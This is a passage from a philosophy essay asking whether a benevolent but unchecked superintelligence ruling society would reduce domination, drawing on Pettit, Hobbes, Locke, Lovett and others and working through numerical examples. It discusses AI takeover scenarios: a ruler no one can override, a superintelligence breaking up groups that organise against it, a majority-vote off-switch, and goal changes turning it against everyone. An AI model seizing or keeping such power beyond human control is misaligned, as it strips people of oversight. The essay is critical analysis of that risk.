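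Pettit's 1997 remark about god-like and machine-like creatures does not change this. It appears in *Republicanism* on the opening page of the chapter "Checking the Republic", just after chapters on what a republican state should do and on its constitutional and democratic form. Pettit worried that real people might not be good enough to keep such a regime going, and he was not looking for a ruler to put above it.

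### What a fair and predictable ruler could still do

Pettit divides the power by which a state might dominate its citizens into three kinds. A state has corralling power if it can force people to live under it or stop them from leaving. It has discriminatory power if it can deal with individuals as it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. It has discretionary power if it can choose as it likes which laws to impose on everyone. How much of this power would a superintelligence lack if it published its rules, never made an exception and let anyone leave?

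Pettit thinks the problem of corralling is fairly easy to solve for ordinary states, because citizens can uphold a constitutional right to leave. They will still have to live under some state, but he attributes this to history and not to the power of any particular state. The same would be true of a superintelligence that governed only Ana's region and could not stop her from moving away. If it governed the whole world, she would have nowhere else to go, and it would be hard to blame history for that, because a single ruler would have closed off every alternative. It could set aside a territory where it left people alone, but it could also take that territory back.

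The usual remedy for discriminatory power is the rule of law. It requires laws to be general, public, coherent and reasonably stable, and officials to interpret them in the same way. A superintelligence could probably meet these requirements better than any human court, as it would have no friends to favour and would never tire. But Pettit distinguishes constraints that citizens impose on officials from ideals that officials choose to follow, and only imposed constraints take power away. He therefore thinks the rule of law probably needs a mixed constitution, with at least an independent judiciary. If the superintelligence treats Ana and her manager alike because it values fairness, it still has discriminatory power but declines to use it. If its design made favouritism impossible, it would lack that power, although it would still have to judge which cases were alike.

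Even then it would keep its discretionary power. Suppose it decides that nobody may work more than twenty hours a week. The rule is public and has no exceptions. Ana wants to work forty hours a week to save for a house, but the rule forbids it. She benefits from the superintelligence's predictability because she can plan around the rule, but she has no say in it. In a democracy, elections and public challenges limit this kind of discretion. People could also vote and protest under a superintelligence, but the results would bind it only if it agreed.

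Ana would sometimes lose votes even in the best democracy, so Pettit needs a way to tell whether shared control protects each individual well enough. Under his tough-luck test, people who dislike a decision, such as a plan to build a prison behind their homes, should have good reason to think it was just bad luck and not necessarily a sign of ill will. They don't have to believe this. Some officials may even have been hostile to them, as long as the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision without the hostility.

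The test applies to systems of popular control, in which the result does not depend on what any official feels about the person affected. If a benevolent superintelligence puts a prison behind Ana's home, she can be sure that it bears her no grudge, but her only assurance is its good character. If it did bear her a grudge, it could put the prison there for that reason, and no vote or court would correct it. She is in the same position as the slave of the kindly master. The superintelligence could do better by choosing the site through a lottery that it was unable to rig. Ana would then have good reason to call the result bad luck, but the superintelligence would still have decided whether to hold a lottery.

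### Whether a machine has a will

Perhaps a superintelligence cannot dominate anyone. On the usual republican view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, only agents can dominate, and an agent must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. The weather dominates us only in a metaphorical sense, and the same might be true of a superintelligence that has no will of its own.

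Pettit's definition of an agent makes this hard to maintain. For him, a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. Consciousness and feelings don't come into it, and he counts a state as an agent. A superintelligence that noticed Ana's manager was cutting her hours, worked out why and stopped him would fit the definition very well. (The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that only persons can be anyone's superiors, but that bears on how bad a machine's power would be, which the section "Whether subjection to a machine is as bad as subjection to a person" discusses.)

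The definition covers two sorts of agent. A plan-making agent can work out what to do in an open range of situations. Pettit's example is a local council that looks for ways to reduce danger to the public on the roads, in schools or at the beach. A plan-taking agent has ready-made plans for a limited number of situations and acts on whichever fits. His example is a team of lifesavers the council hires, who know what to do if a current sweeps a swimmer out to sea, someone gets cramp in deep water, or waves are dragging someone towards rocks.

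Pettit draws the distinction to answer an objection. Simpson (2017) argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. If that is right, citizens are dominated whatever they do, and a superintelligence would differ from a democracy only in degree. Pettit replies that the people of a democracy are a plan-taking team. They have ready plans for voting a government out or challenging it in court, but no plan for persecuting Ana. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

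The reply works for a people because its plans are limited, but a superintelligence's plans would not have those limits. It would be valuable largely because it could plan for situations that nobody had foreseen, and it could use the same ability to work out how to persecute Ana if it decided to.

Building a plan-taking machine instead, one that only carried out a fixed list of responses, would not be enough to prevent domination. Pettit used to hold that plan-taking teams have no will, but he now sets that assumption aside and says that a team of lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if it had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Similarly, a machine with a short list of plans could still dominate people if one of those plans gave it unlimited discretion over a basic liberty.

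A simpler machine might escape the problem. A device that only caught fists moving towards a face above a certain speed would have almost nothing to decide, so it would be odd to say that Ines was in its power, although anyone who could change its settings might dominate her. But Karl would still have the money and the lease, and the device would not help Ana, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a manager might punish a worker for complaining. A machine that protected her would have to interpret what people are doing and choose a response, and that ability would give it as much of a will as Pettit's definition requires.

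## Whether freedom from private masters can rest on an unchecked protector

A superintelligence able to protect Ana from her manager would also have unchecked power over her. The manager could no longer punish her for complaining, which supporters of the net-gain claim would count as a gain in freedom. Some republicans would deny that it is a gain, because Ana may not be free of the manager if she is safe from him only while an unchecked ruler chooses to restrain him. Premise 3 would then lack a gain to offset the domination that the superintelligence adds.

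### The bargain in Hobbes, Rousseau and Locke

Hobbes described this exchange in chapter XVIII of *Leviathan* (1651), written in the wake of the English civil war. People agree with one another to treat everything a sovereign does as their own act, in return for peace and protection. The sovereign, who may be one man or an assembly, agrees to nothing, so he cannot break the bargain, and his subjects may not replace or punish him. Hobbes thought it would be pointless to attach conditions, because if a subject complained that the sovereign had broken them, no judge could settle the dispute and the two sides would return to fighting.

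Hobbes also thought that subjects would be equal in the presence of such a power, as servants are in the presence of their master. He added that some shine more than others once they are out of the sovereign's sight. A seventeenth-century king couldn't see into most homes and workshops, so husbands and employers had plenty of room to dominate others. A superintelligence that watched every home and payroll would always be present, so Ana and her manager would always be equals.

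Hobbes knew that people would call this a miserable condition, since it exposes them to the passions of someone with unlimited power. He answered that any government strong enough to protect people has the same power, and that the worst it is likely to do is slight compared with civil war. He added that rulers gain little by harming their subjects, because a ruler's strength depends on that of the subjects. This last reason would not apply to a superintelligence that needed nobody's cooperation. It could ruin Ana without weakening itself, so only its good character would protect her.

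Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), replied that people can be tranquil in a dungeon too. The Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave lived there quietly while they waited to be eaten. Yet Rousseau's own scheme at first sounds a lot like Hobbes's. In Book II he wants each citizen to be independent of every other citizen and heavily dependent on the city, because only the state's strength can keep its members free. But the citizens themselves make up Rousseau's city. Each gives himself to the whole community and gains over the others the same right he gives up, so Rousseau concludes that each gives himself to nobody. Under a superintelligence, Ana would be independent of her fellow citizens and dependent on something above them, but she would gain no right over it in exchange.

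Rousseau's argument about children applies however kind the ruler is. Even if people could sign away their own liberty, he says, they could not sign away their children's. For an arbitrary government to be legitimate, every generation would have to be able to accept or reject it, and then it would no longer be arbitrary. If everyone now alive voted to put the superintelligence in charge, their grandchildren would live under it with no way to vote it out.

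The best-known reply to Hobbes's kind of bargain comes from Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1690). Locke admits that an absolute monarch's subjects have laws and judges to protect them from one another, but he compares this to an owner keeping his working animals from hurting one another because he profits from them. Nothing protects the subjects from the monarch himself. To accept this, Locke says, people would have to be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Later in the *Second Treatise*, he adds that someone exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than someone exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men.

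### What is left of Locke's reply if the ruler is good

Most of Locke's reasons concern what human rulers are like. He thinks absolute power does not improve anyone's character, and that a man who would be violent in the woods of America would probably be no better on a throne. His comparison with 100,000 men rests partly on the same worry, since he says nobody can be sure the commander's will is better than other men's. If the superintelligence is good and always will be, these reasons do not apply.

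Locke praises some unchecked rulers. He believes that early peoples often put one excellent man in charge, with no safeguard except his known honesty and wisdom, and that these rulers generally used their power for the public good. Without them, he says, young societies would not have survived. But in a passage that the study guide SparkNotes quotes, he calls the reigns of good princes the most dangerous to liberty, because their successors claimed as a right whatever people had let the good ones do. A superintelligence need not die, but it might rewrite itself or, like Goertzel's AI Nanny, hand over power to a more intelligent successor. It is a lot to assume that its goodwill would last through every such change.

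Even if it did last, Locke would have an objection that does not depend on the ruler's character. He thinks people live in civil society only if they have a common judge who can settle their disputes. Nobody can judge between an absolute prince and his subjects, so they are still in the state of nature in relation to him. They are worse off than in the ordinary state of nature because he does not let them judge or defend their own rights. Suppose the superintelligence wrongly concludes that Ana has been stealing from the warehouse and moves her to another job. She can appeal, but the superintelligence will be judging its own decision. This is a problem even if the mistake was honest.

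This is a strong objection to the superintelligence's power over Ana, but it doesn't show that her manager still has power over her. Locke's foolish people have protected themselves from the polecats, and he never suggests that the lions make the polecats more dangerous.

### Two readings of Ana's release

Whether Ana is free of her manager depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine him turning against her. On a pairwise reading, we look only at the two of them. Simpson discusses a test of this kind, which Niko Kolodny devised on the republicans' behalf. We imagine that the manager wants to punish Ana, keep everyone else's will fixed, and see whether he succeeds. The superintelligence is still determined to stop him, so he fails, and Ana is free of him. Simpson explains that the other wills have to stay fixed because, if the protectors' wills could change too, nobody could ever rely on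 the police to free them from anyone.

Simpson's own case of three masters and a slave supports this reading. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could do it together. One is eager to, and the other two refuse. Simpson says the eager master does not dominate the slave, because he can do nothing without help, but each of the others does, because she could change her mind and help him. Ana's manager is like the eager master and so does not dominate her. The superintelligence does dominate her, because it is like a master whose refusal keeps the slave safe, and it could also hurt Ana without any help.

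If republican freedom is read as a status, protection alone is not enough. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, describe a free person as someone who is suitably protected, and as well as everyone else, under a shared law. They also hold that the people must control the state that provides this protection. Ana has the protection but no share in controlling its provider, so she is secure only as long as the provider allows it.

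The pairwise reading can give odd results when the protector is unchecked. Suppose the superintelligence protects warehouse workers on Monday, stops on Tuesday because it decides some fear is good for them, and resumes on Wednesday. On the pairwise reading, Ana, one of the workers, is free of her manager on Monday, unfree on Tuesday and free again on Wednesday, though neither she nor her manager has done anything. A slave is free of the overseer in the same sense on days when the master has told the overseer to leave him alone.

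The two readings seldom conflict in ordinary politics. If the police protect Ana and citizens control the police, she is free of her manager on both. But according to Lovett and Pettit, republicans disagree about a related point, which is who must control the powerful party. Some think the person at risk must do so herself, at least indirectly, while others allow her allies or well-designed laws to do it for her. A benevolent superintelligence would presumably count as Ana's ally, so it would free her from her manager on the more permissive view but not on the stricter one.

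For comparing the amount of domination before and after, the pairwise reading seems better. Pettit's definition requires a dominator to have the power now, and the manager doesn't have it, even if the superintelligence could give it back to him tomorrow. The status reading would also count one fact twice. Ana's dependence on the superintelligence's goodwill is already the domination that the superintelligence adds. If the same dependence also meant that the manager still dominated her, the change would look worse than it is. (Pettit's split between justice and legitimacy keeps the two apart in much the same way.)

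But then a defender of the net-gain claim can't say that Ana has become a free person. On the status reading, no one is free under an unchecked superintelligence, however few private masters are left. People who now live fairly securely in a decent democracy would lose their status as free people. The defender can claim at most that there would be less domination among people who are all unfree, and whether that is true depends on how one large power compares with many small ones.

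### A society of good people

A superintelligence could also make Ana safe from her manager by leaving all managers their powers and making them so good, through education or therapy, that they never misused those powers. Like therapy for Karl, this would leave the workers dependent on their managers' goodwill. But if the superintelligence restrained the managers instead, the workers would depend on its goodwill, and it isn't obvious why this should make them freer.

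Guillery, in *Domination and Enforcement*, raises this problem for ordinary states. James Madison wrote that people would need no government if they were angels. Pettit disagrees, because even among morally committed people the weak would depend on the strong to stay committed, and a state could end that dependence. Guillery argues that it could not. He imagines a stateless society in which everyone is perfectly moral and there is no serious scarcity. Enforcement could not reduce abuse there, because there is none. It could remove a strong person's power to interfere, but the enforcer would have to be even stronger. So a state would make people freer only if they controlled it and their control did not depend on its willingness to comply.

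Guillery thinks the usual ways of restraining a state do not make its citizens free. A constitution can divide power among many officials, which makes it unlikely that enough of them will agree to persecute someone. But enough of them still could, and persecution was already unlikely in the moral society. Citizens can also threaten to revolt, but someone whom the state has singled out needs many others to join her. In the moral society, too, her neighbours would help her against a strong man who turned on her. If such help is enough to make people free, they didn't need the state, and if it isn't, the state has not freed them either.

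A republican could reply that an equal share in controlling the state is enough, and that no citizen is entitled to control it alone because she would then dominate everyone else. This is a reasonable defence of democracy, but it doesn't defeat Guillery's comparison, because people in the moral society could also have an equal share in controlling the strong. The superintelligence fails his condition by definition, since people can influence it only as far as it lets them. It would also do worse than the moral society because it would have enough power to interfere with the entire society, which Guillery points out nobody in the moral society has.

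Ana doesn't live among angels, and Guillery accepts that people as they are may need a state, which may secure more freedom than it takes away. He objects to the idea that a state would be an improvement however good people were. Someone could defend the superintelligence on the same practical grounds, as a remedy for how managers and husbands actually behave. But goodwill must then count equally for the superintelligence and for the people whose power it removes. If the superintelligence's power matters less because it will never misuse it, then so does the power of the seven employers in ten who would never misuse theirs, and removing that power achieves less. If unused power matters in full, the superintelligence's power does too. Guillery suspects that people do care how likely others are to interfere with them, but he takes this as a sign that they care about more than non-domination.

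Guillery also makes a distinction that seems more favourable to the net-gain claim. Suppose two neighbours each have a key to the other's house. Each is in the other's power, but neither is inferior. He suggests that domination is troubling mainly when it is asymmetrical, meaning that one party has a power over the other that the other can't match. He is not sure that Pettit would agree. An advantage of the suggestion is that much of the unavoidable mutual dependence in ordinary life would not count as troubling.

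A superintelligence could put Ana and her manager roughly in the position of the two neighbours, but it would be like a landlord who has keys to both their houses while nobody has a key to his. Hobbes's servants are likewise equal to one another and all below their master. Rousseau tried to avoid this by having each citizen gain the same right over the others that he gives them over himself. If only asymmetrical domination matters, the superintelligence would end a very large number of unequal relationships, but it would also put every human being on the lower side of a relationship more unequal than any of those.

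### Whether a crowd can be a master

Simpson argues that no society could give people the status that republicans want. If he is right, it would be unfair to fault a superintelligence for not providing it. In another version of his case, a slave has three benevolent masters, two of whom would have to change their minds before anything happened to him. Simpson says they still dominate him. He would still have reason to stay in their favor, and only their own good character restrains them.

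Simpson also gives a more realistic example. Within living memory, villagers in parts of India lynched Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, for taking water from wells that upper castes also used. Suppose a strong young Dalit with a knife could fight off any single attacker. If an angry man from the highest caste looks for someone to help attack him, the Dalit's safety depends on the other villagers refusing. Now suppose the whole village has rejected the caste system, and the Dalit pumps his water without worrying. Simpson argues that he is still unfree by republican standards, because only the villagers' convictions have changed and they could change back.

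If this is right, any crowd that could overpower someone dominates them, even if its members have never thought of acting together. Simpson says republicans cannot deny that such loose groups have power, because they rely on one such group, the people, to keep the state in check. Locke's 100,000 separate men would also be more dangerous than he assumed, since nothing guarantees that they will stay separate.

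This would help the net-gain claim in one way, because everyone would already be living under domination that no democracy could end, and a superintelligence might reduce it by stopping mobs. But Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue, since people can't live in society without being exposed to one another's power. A ruler whose virtue was completely reliable might then be no threat to freedom. But neither would a kind employer, so the superintelligence would add no freedom by taking away a kind employer's power. This would also no longer be an argument about non-domination, which Simpson thinks we should give up as an account of freedom.

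Lovett and Pettit reply that a group that might become able to attack someone is not yet able to. Their example is a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could overpower her together, though neither could alone. Suppose two of them even want to attack her and would be willing to do it together. They still can't unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows, and they both see some way of arranging it, such as an obvious time and place. In a healthy society they will probably never find out about each other, because it is risky to go around asking who would like to attack a jogger. Lovett and Pettit call a group that meets these conditions a capable team, and they say that only capable teams dominate. (Pettit's later remarks about plan-taking agents develop the same idea.)

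In a healthy democracy, the people can act as a team against an unconstitutional government, because everyone knows that protesters would find support and civic groups are ready to organise them. But someone who tried to organise the same people against a random individual would be condemned.

This seems right about the jogger, but less so about people whom many others dislike. One of Lovett and Pettit's own examples is a Black customer who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help throw him out, so they are a capable team without having planned anything. Guillery worries that the people's power to resist could turn into something similar. Citizens who are ready to defend their constitution need a shared idea of what it requires. If they came to believe that it required persecuting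 a minority, they would still have their organisations and their confidence in one another's support. No further institution could restrain them, because the people would have to control that institution too.

### Combining against the protector

Lovett and Pettit think governments can protect people like the café customer by making it harder for others to gang up on them. A superintelligence could do this far more effectively than any government, but some of its methods would also prevent people from resisting it. It might intercept the messages through which people discover that they share a grievance, or break up gatherings before anyone had made a plan. This would stop political protests as well as lynch mobs, because both depend on people finding out that others feel the same way.

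The superintelligence could try to stop only the harmful groups. In the democracy Lovett and Pettit describe, citizens decide which groups are harmful, by supporting some calls to action and condemning others. Under a superintelligence, the ruler would decide. If a crowd marched against the superintelligence, it would have to decide whether the crowd was a mob, and it would be judging its own case, as Locke complained that monarchs do.

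A better method would be for the superintelligence to let people organise freely and intervene only when they tried to use force on someone. The customers in the café could say what they liked, but they would be unable to use force on the man they wanted to throw out. The superintelligence could then protect individuals from crowds while people kept all their networks and their practice in working together.

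However, being good at organising would not give them control. Lovett and Pettit's conditions require the group to have a strategy for acting on its shared wish, but even a general strike might achieve nothing against this ruler. A million people could gather outside its data centre, all knowing that everyone there wanted it gone, and still have no way to remove it.

Engineers could give people a check on the superintelligence's power, perhaps a switch that worked only if more than half of all adults voted to use it. But the superintelligence might be the only thing protecting the man in the café, and a hostile majority could switch it off. If Simpson is right, the man must depend either on the crowd or on a machine that the crowd can't control. If Lovett and Pettit are right, a healthy democracy can avoid this choice, because its people can check their rulers without being able to turn on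 him. An unchecked protector therefore has most to offer minorities in societies where the majority is ready to act against them.

Even if people began with some control over the superintelligence, they might gradually lose the ability to exercise that control. Lovett and Pettit expect resistance to be weak where the authorities intimidate citizens and where citizens are too comfortable to care about politics. They think memories of successful protests help by showing people what to do. A benevolent superintelligence wouldn't intimidate anyone, but it would make people very comfortable and give them few reasons to protest. Locke describes something similar in early kingdoms, where people who had never experienced oppression did not bother to think of ways to restrain their kings. The superintelligence might notice the problem and give in to a protest now and then to keep people in practice.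 But because it would be choosing to give in, people would get better at persuading it without learning how to stop a ruler that refused to listen.

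## How to add up domination of different kinds

To judge premise 3, we have to compare the manager's power to cut Ana's hours with a superintelligence's power over nearly everything she does, and then do the same for everyone else. Republicans rarely make this calculation, and those who do disagree about what to count. Their disagreement matters because the same superintelligence can quadruple total domination on one measure and cut it by more than four-fifths on another.

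### How dominated one person is

In *Republicanism*, Pettit treated domination as varying in extent, which is how many choices a power reaches, and in intensity, which is how unchecked the power is over those choices. Ana's manager can interfere with what she says at work and how much she earns, but not with her religion. If a tribunal would reverse some of the worst things he might do to her, his power is also less intense than it could be. A superintelligence that nobody can overrule has power of about the greatest possible extent and intensity.

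Pettit later gave a longer list of the ways in which domination of a single choice can vary:

- how congenial the dominator finds intrusion
- whether the power comes from a passing opportunity, like a mugger's, or from a lasting advantage
- whether the dominator ever uses it
- whether the dominator can remove an option, attach a light or heavy penalty to it, or misrepresent it
- how many obstacles and risks the dominator faces

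An unchecked superintelligence would have a lasting advantage, every method of interference and no obstacles. Its distaste for intrusion would be the main thing in its favour. Distaste is a slightly surprising item on the list, since Pettit also holds that an inner obstacle ends domination only if it makes someone unable to interfere. Perhaps he means that a strong aversion makes interference harder without making it impossible. But aversion can't count for much. If it did, a slaveholder who strongly disliked interfering would hardly dominate anyone.

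Pettit doesn't add up the results, partly because measurement is difficult and partly on principle. In the republican tradition, to be a free person is to be equally free with others, and if freedom depended on totals, people would nearly always be unequally free. He therefore asks whether each person has an adequate and equal breadth of choice (his later word for something like extent) and an adequate and equal depth of protection. Everyone who has both is a free person, even if some have more undominated choices than others.

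### Lovett's sum

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett holds that a society is just to the extent that its basic institutions minimise the expected sum of domination, with each person's domination counting equally. Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, give a similar principle that policy should minimise domination as far as is feasible. A superintelligence could make feasible much that no government has managed, so this principle might require much more of a society that was able to build one.

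In calculating expected domination, Lovett averages over how much domination there will be, but he counts an existing power in full even if its holder probably won't use it. Suppose a new constitution has a 10 percent chance of collapsing into tyranny. Its expected domination includes a tenth of the domination people would suffer under the tyrant. But if the tyrant is already in power and there is a 10 percent chance that he will persecute someone this year, his power counts in full.

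Cotton explains that, for Lovett, domination also requires a social relationship, which exists only if what each party should do depends on what the other does. Cotton finds this odd. He imagines a factory owner who dumps waste on a poor farmer's land and whom no plea, threat or payment could move. Since nothing the farmer does affects what the owner does, on Lovett's view they have no social relationship, and so the owner doesn't dominate the farmer. By the same reasoning, a ruler so powerful that its subjects could not affect its plans would dominate nobody. That can't be right, and a sum that included this condition would leave out some of the worst rulers imaginable. The superintelligence in Ana's case would still count, because it responds to what people do.

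### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Each power over a person gets a score from 0 to 1, equal to its extent multiplied by its intensity. A power scores 1 if it reaches all of the person's basic liberties and nothing checks it. It scores 0.5 if it reaches half of them unchecked, or if it reaches all of them but checks halve its intensity.

Imagine a society of 1,000 people who all live under a partly checked state, which gives each of them a domination score of 0.1. Ingham and Lovett (2022) argue in *Domination and democratic legislation* that a power to make laws always creates a new site of domination, even when it is democratically organised, so a small positive score seems fair, though some republicans would object that a good democracy should score 0. Of these people, 300 also have a private master, such as a husband or employer, who scores 0.5.

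| Arrangement | Calculation | Total domination |
|---|---|---|
| The present | 1,000 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.5 | 250 |
| A superintelligence scoring 0.2 replaces the state and ends private domination | 1,000 × 0.2 | 200 |
| The same superintelligence, with the state left as before | 1,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.1 | 300 |
| A fully unchecked superintelligence replaces the state and ends private domination | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |

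At present the state contributes 100 to the total and the private masters contribute 150. If a superintelligence replaces both, the total falls only if the superintelligence scores less than 0.25 per person. If the state remains, the superintelligence must score less than 0.15, because only the private domination goes away. A fully unchecked superintelligence scores 1 for everyone, so if it replaces both, the total rises to four times what it was.

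More generally, let *p* be the average private domination per person, *s* the state's score and *m* the superintelligence's score. If the superintelligence replaces the state, total domination falls only if *m* is less than *p* + *s*. If the state remains, the total falls only if *m* is less than *p*. For a total master, *m* is 1. So on a sum based on power, a total master can reduce the total only if people on average already bear more domination than one total master would impose.

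This condition is very hard to meet. In the example, a total master who replaced the state would lower the total only if there were more than 1,800 relationships with a private master, instead of 300. Even abolishing slavery might not be enough. Suppose the 300 people were slaves, each with an owner who scored 1. The total would start at 400, and a total master would still raise it to 1,000. The slaves would gain nothing, because each would exchange one total master for another.

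The result doesn't depend much on giving everyone equal weight. Suppose the superintelligence scores 0.3 and replaces the state. The 300 people with private masters go from 0.6 to 0.3, while the other 700 go from 0.1 to 0.3. Total domination rises from 250 to 300, so Lovett would count this as a loss. Someone who gave priority to the worst off could reasonably call it an improvement. But they couldn't say the same of a fully unchecked superintelligence, since the 300 would go from 0.6 to 1.

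### Many masters at once

People could suffer more domination than a single total master would impose if several others had power over them. The most obvious case is a lawless society in which everyone can attack everyone else. Republicans used to assume that domination required one party to be more powerful than the other, which would rule out domination between equals. Andreas Schmidt challenged this assumption in 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined two equally skilled gunslingers in a state of nature. Whoever draws first can end the other's choices for good, and nothing checks either of them, so Schmidt says they dominate each other.

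Lovett found this convincing and dropped unequal power from his own definition, but others were not convinced. Callum Zavos MacRae replied in 2024 that although each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will, neither dominates the other, because the complaint against slaveholders and tyrants was always about unequal status. Andreas Bengtson argued that the gunslingers' power is unequal after all.

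Schmidt seems right about what the gunslingers lack. Neither can speak his mind without wondering whether the other will shoot him, and it is little comfort that the other has the same worry. On Pettit's definition, too, each gunslinger dominates the other, because each has the power to interfere at will. MacRae may have identified another wrong that the gunslingers avoid, but they would both be freer if someone took away their guns.

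If mutual domination counts, the total before a superintelligence arrives could be large. Suppose each of the 1,000 people could attack any of the other 999, and each of these powers scores only 0.01 because most attacks would fail. Each person would then bear a total of 9.99, almost ten times the score for living under a total master. A total master who disarmed everyone would reduce each person's total to 1. Hobbes would have liked this result, but Locke would not have, because he preferred 100,000 separate masters to one commander of 100,000 men.

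But the calculation assumes that powers over the same choices add up without limit. Someone whose master can already take all her basic liberties has none left for a second master to threaten. If we therefore cap each person's domination score at 1, a master with total power over everyone can never reduce total domination, even in a lawless society, because everyone would score the maximum. The cap also implies, oddly, that a slave would be no more dominated after gaining five more owners, even though she would have five more people to placate, any of whom could ruin her.

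The right rule is probably somewhere in between, with each extra master adding less domination than the one before. We can assess the net-gain claim for a fairly decent modern society without settling the exact rule, because most people there are not in the power of even one total master. The claim is much stronger for a society close to civil war, but only if extra masters keep adding a good deal of domination.

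### What could lower the superintelligence's score

The superintelligence's score would fall if its power reached fewer basic liberties or faced a real check. Lovett's early work suggests another way to lower it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that power dominates unless effective rules, procedures or goals that are common knowledge reliably constrain it. On this view, the people subject to the power don't have to control the rules. A superintelligence could publish its goals and rules and follow them more faithfully than any government, so it might seem to score close to 0.

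Lovett accepted that, on this account of constraint, racial segregation in the American South or apartheid might have stopped being domination if the authorities had adhered strictly to explicit rules. He thought such a regime would still be oppressive, but most republicans would also want to call it domination. His view also gives less support to the case for an unchecked superintelligence than it appears to. He denied that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves, so rules that the superintelligence could set aside whenever it liked would not lower its domination score.

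### Counting free people instead

Pettit's approach replaces the sum with a threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that anyone who scores 0.15 or less has enough protection to count as a free person. In the example, 700 of the 1,000 people are free at present. A superintelligence that replaced the state and scored 0.12 would make all 1,000 free. One that scored 0.2 would lower the total from 250 to 200 but leave nobody free, because everyone would be above the threshold. The same change can therefore be an improvement by Lovett's sum and a loss by a count of free people. A fully unchecked superintelligence would be worse by both measures, since it would raise the total and leave nobody free.

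A single threshold simplifies Pettit's view, because he uses separate tests for private and public power. All 1,000 people might pass the eyeball test with one another but fail the tough-luck test with the superintelligence. Pettit gives no way to weigh one result against the other, so his theory doesn't yield a net figure. A defender of premise 3 who wants one has to add a method of weighing them.

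### Weighting power by the chance of its use

So far, a power has counted in full whether or not its holder is likely to use it. An example from Ian Shapiro, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this look like a mistake. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he only beats up Black children. He has the same physical power over the white children, so on a simple measure of power he dominates them just as much. But the Black children are plainly in a worse position, so this measure leaves out something important.

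The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer offer a measure that can add up domination of different kinds. They are not republicans, and they think only prevention makes someone unfree. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions that others leave open to her, weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent them. Counting combinations lets them explain how threats reduce freedom. If Ana's manager docks her a day's pay for complaining, she can still complain, but she can't complain and keep the money.

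They treat unused power in the same way. A slave who has to flatter his master to avoid a beating has lost the freedom to refuse to flatter and still go unbeaten. But if the master would never beat him whatever he did, he has lost very little. Kramer imagines a gentle giant, much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours, who could easily rule them but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant makes his neighbours hardly less free. Unlike the giant, a superintelligence would intervene in marriages and workplaces every day, but it might be just as unlikely to turn on Ana.

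A rough version of this approach multiplies each score in the example by the chance that the holder will use the power against a person's basic liberties in a given year. (Stopping Karl from hitting Ines doesn't count, because hitting people is not a basic liberty.) Suppose the chance is 30 percent for a private master, 10 percent for the state and 1 percent for the superintelligence. The private masters contribute 300 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 45 and the state contributes 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10, for a present total of 55. A fully unchecked superintelligence that replaced the state and ended private domination would bring the total to 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10. That is a fall of 82 percent, whereas the total quadrupled when power counted in full.

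The superintelligence produces a net gain in republican freedom as long as its chance of interfering is below 5.5 percent. A defender of the net-gain claim who expects a benevolent superintelligence to be much safer than that would still have to show that its total chance of interfering, counting every way it could go wrong, is below 5.5 percent.

### A failure that strikes everyone at once

A 1 percent annual chance of interference for each of 1,000 people could describe two very different risks. The superintelligence might make separate mistakes about individuals and wrongly interfere with about ten of them in an average year. Or it might treat everyone perfectly for decades, with a 1 percent chance each year that a design error or a change in its goals turns it against all of them. The expected number of victims per year is ten in both cases, so an average alone does not distinguish them.

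The risk is easier to estimate with many masters than with one. A society with 300 private masters can count how many abuse their power and revise its estimate every year, but a single superintelligence's good record is weak evidence about failures that would affect everyone. If the chance of such a failure were 1 percent a year, the probability of ten years without one would be 90 percent. If the chance were 6 percent a year, which is enough to reverse the verdict, that probability would still be 54 percent.

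A failure of the whole system might also be permanent. Other people can still help a wife whose husband starts hitting her, and a cruel human tyrant eventually dies. If a superintelligence turned on everyone, nobody would be left to stop it. Suppose the chance of this is 1 percent a year and people never recover. By the sixth year, the chance that it has already happened is 5.9 percent, so expected interference is higher than it was before the superintelligence. After fifty years the chance is nearly 40 percent, and the expected total for that year is about 395 instead of 10. For the chance that it has already happened to average less than 5.5 percent over the fifty years, the annual chance would have to be less than about one in 450.

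So even someone who accepts weighting by probability can't rely on the superintelligence's good behaviour in ordinary cases. The result depends almost entirely on the small probability of permanent failure, which is very hard to estimate. The gain in the example is real if that probability is low enough, but an annual risk that looks small may be much too large for a ruler that nobody can replace.

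*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (Bryan 2021) describes an example of a threat of this kind that Gerald Gaus used to argue against republicans. A former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. He was very unlikely to launch them, and nobody knew he had them. Gaus accepted that the general made people a little less secure, but thought it absurd to say that they became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

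Some republicans reply that the general doesn't dominate anyone because he has no social relationship with the people he could kill. Bryan rejects this because people can be in someone's power without knowing it, and he accepts that the general makes those people less free. He thinks the example shows weaknesses in a society's protections that missile defences, international law and better monitoring of weapons could repair. He extends the argument to large economic powers such as OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which could raise prices sharply without answering to the people affected.

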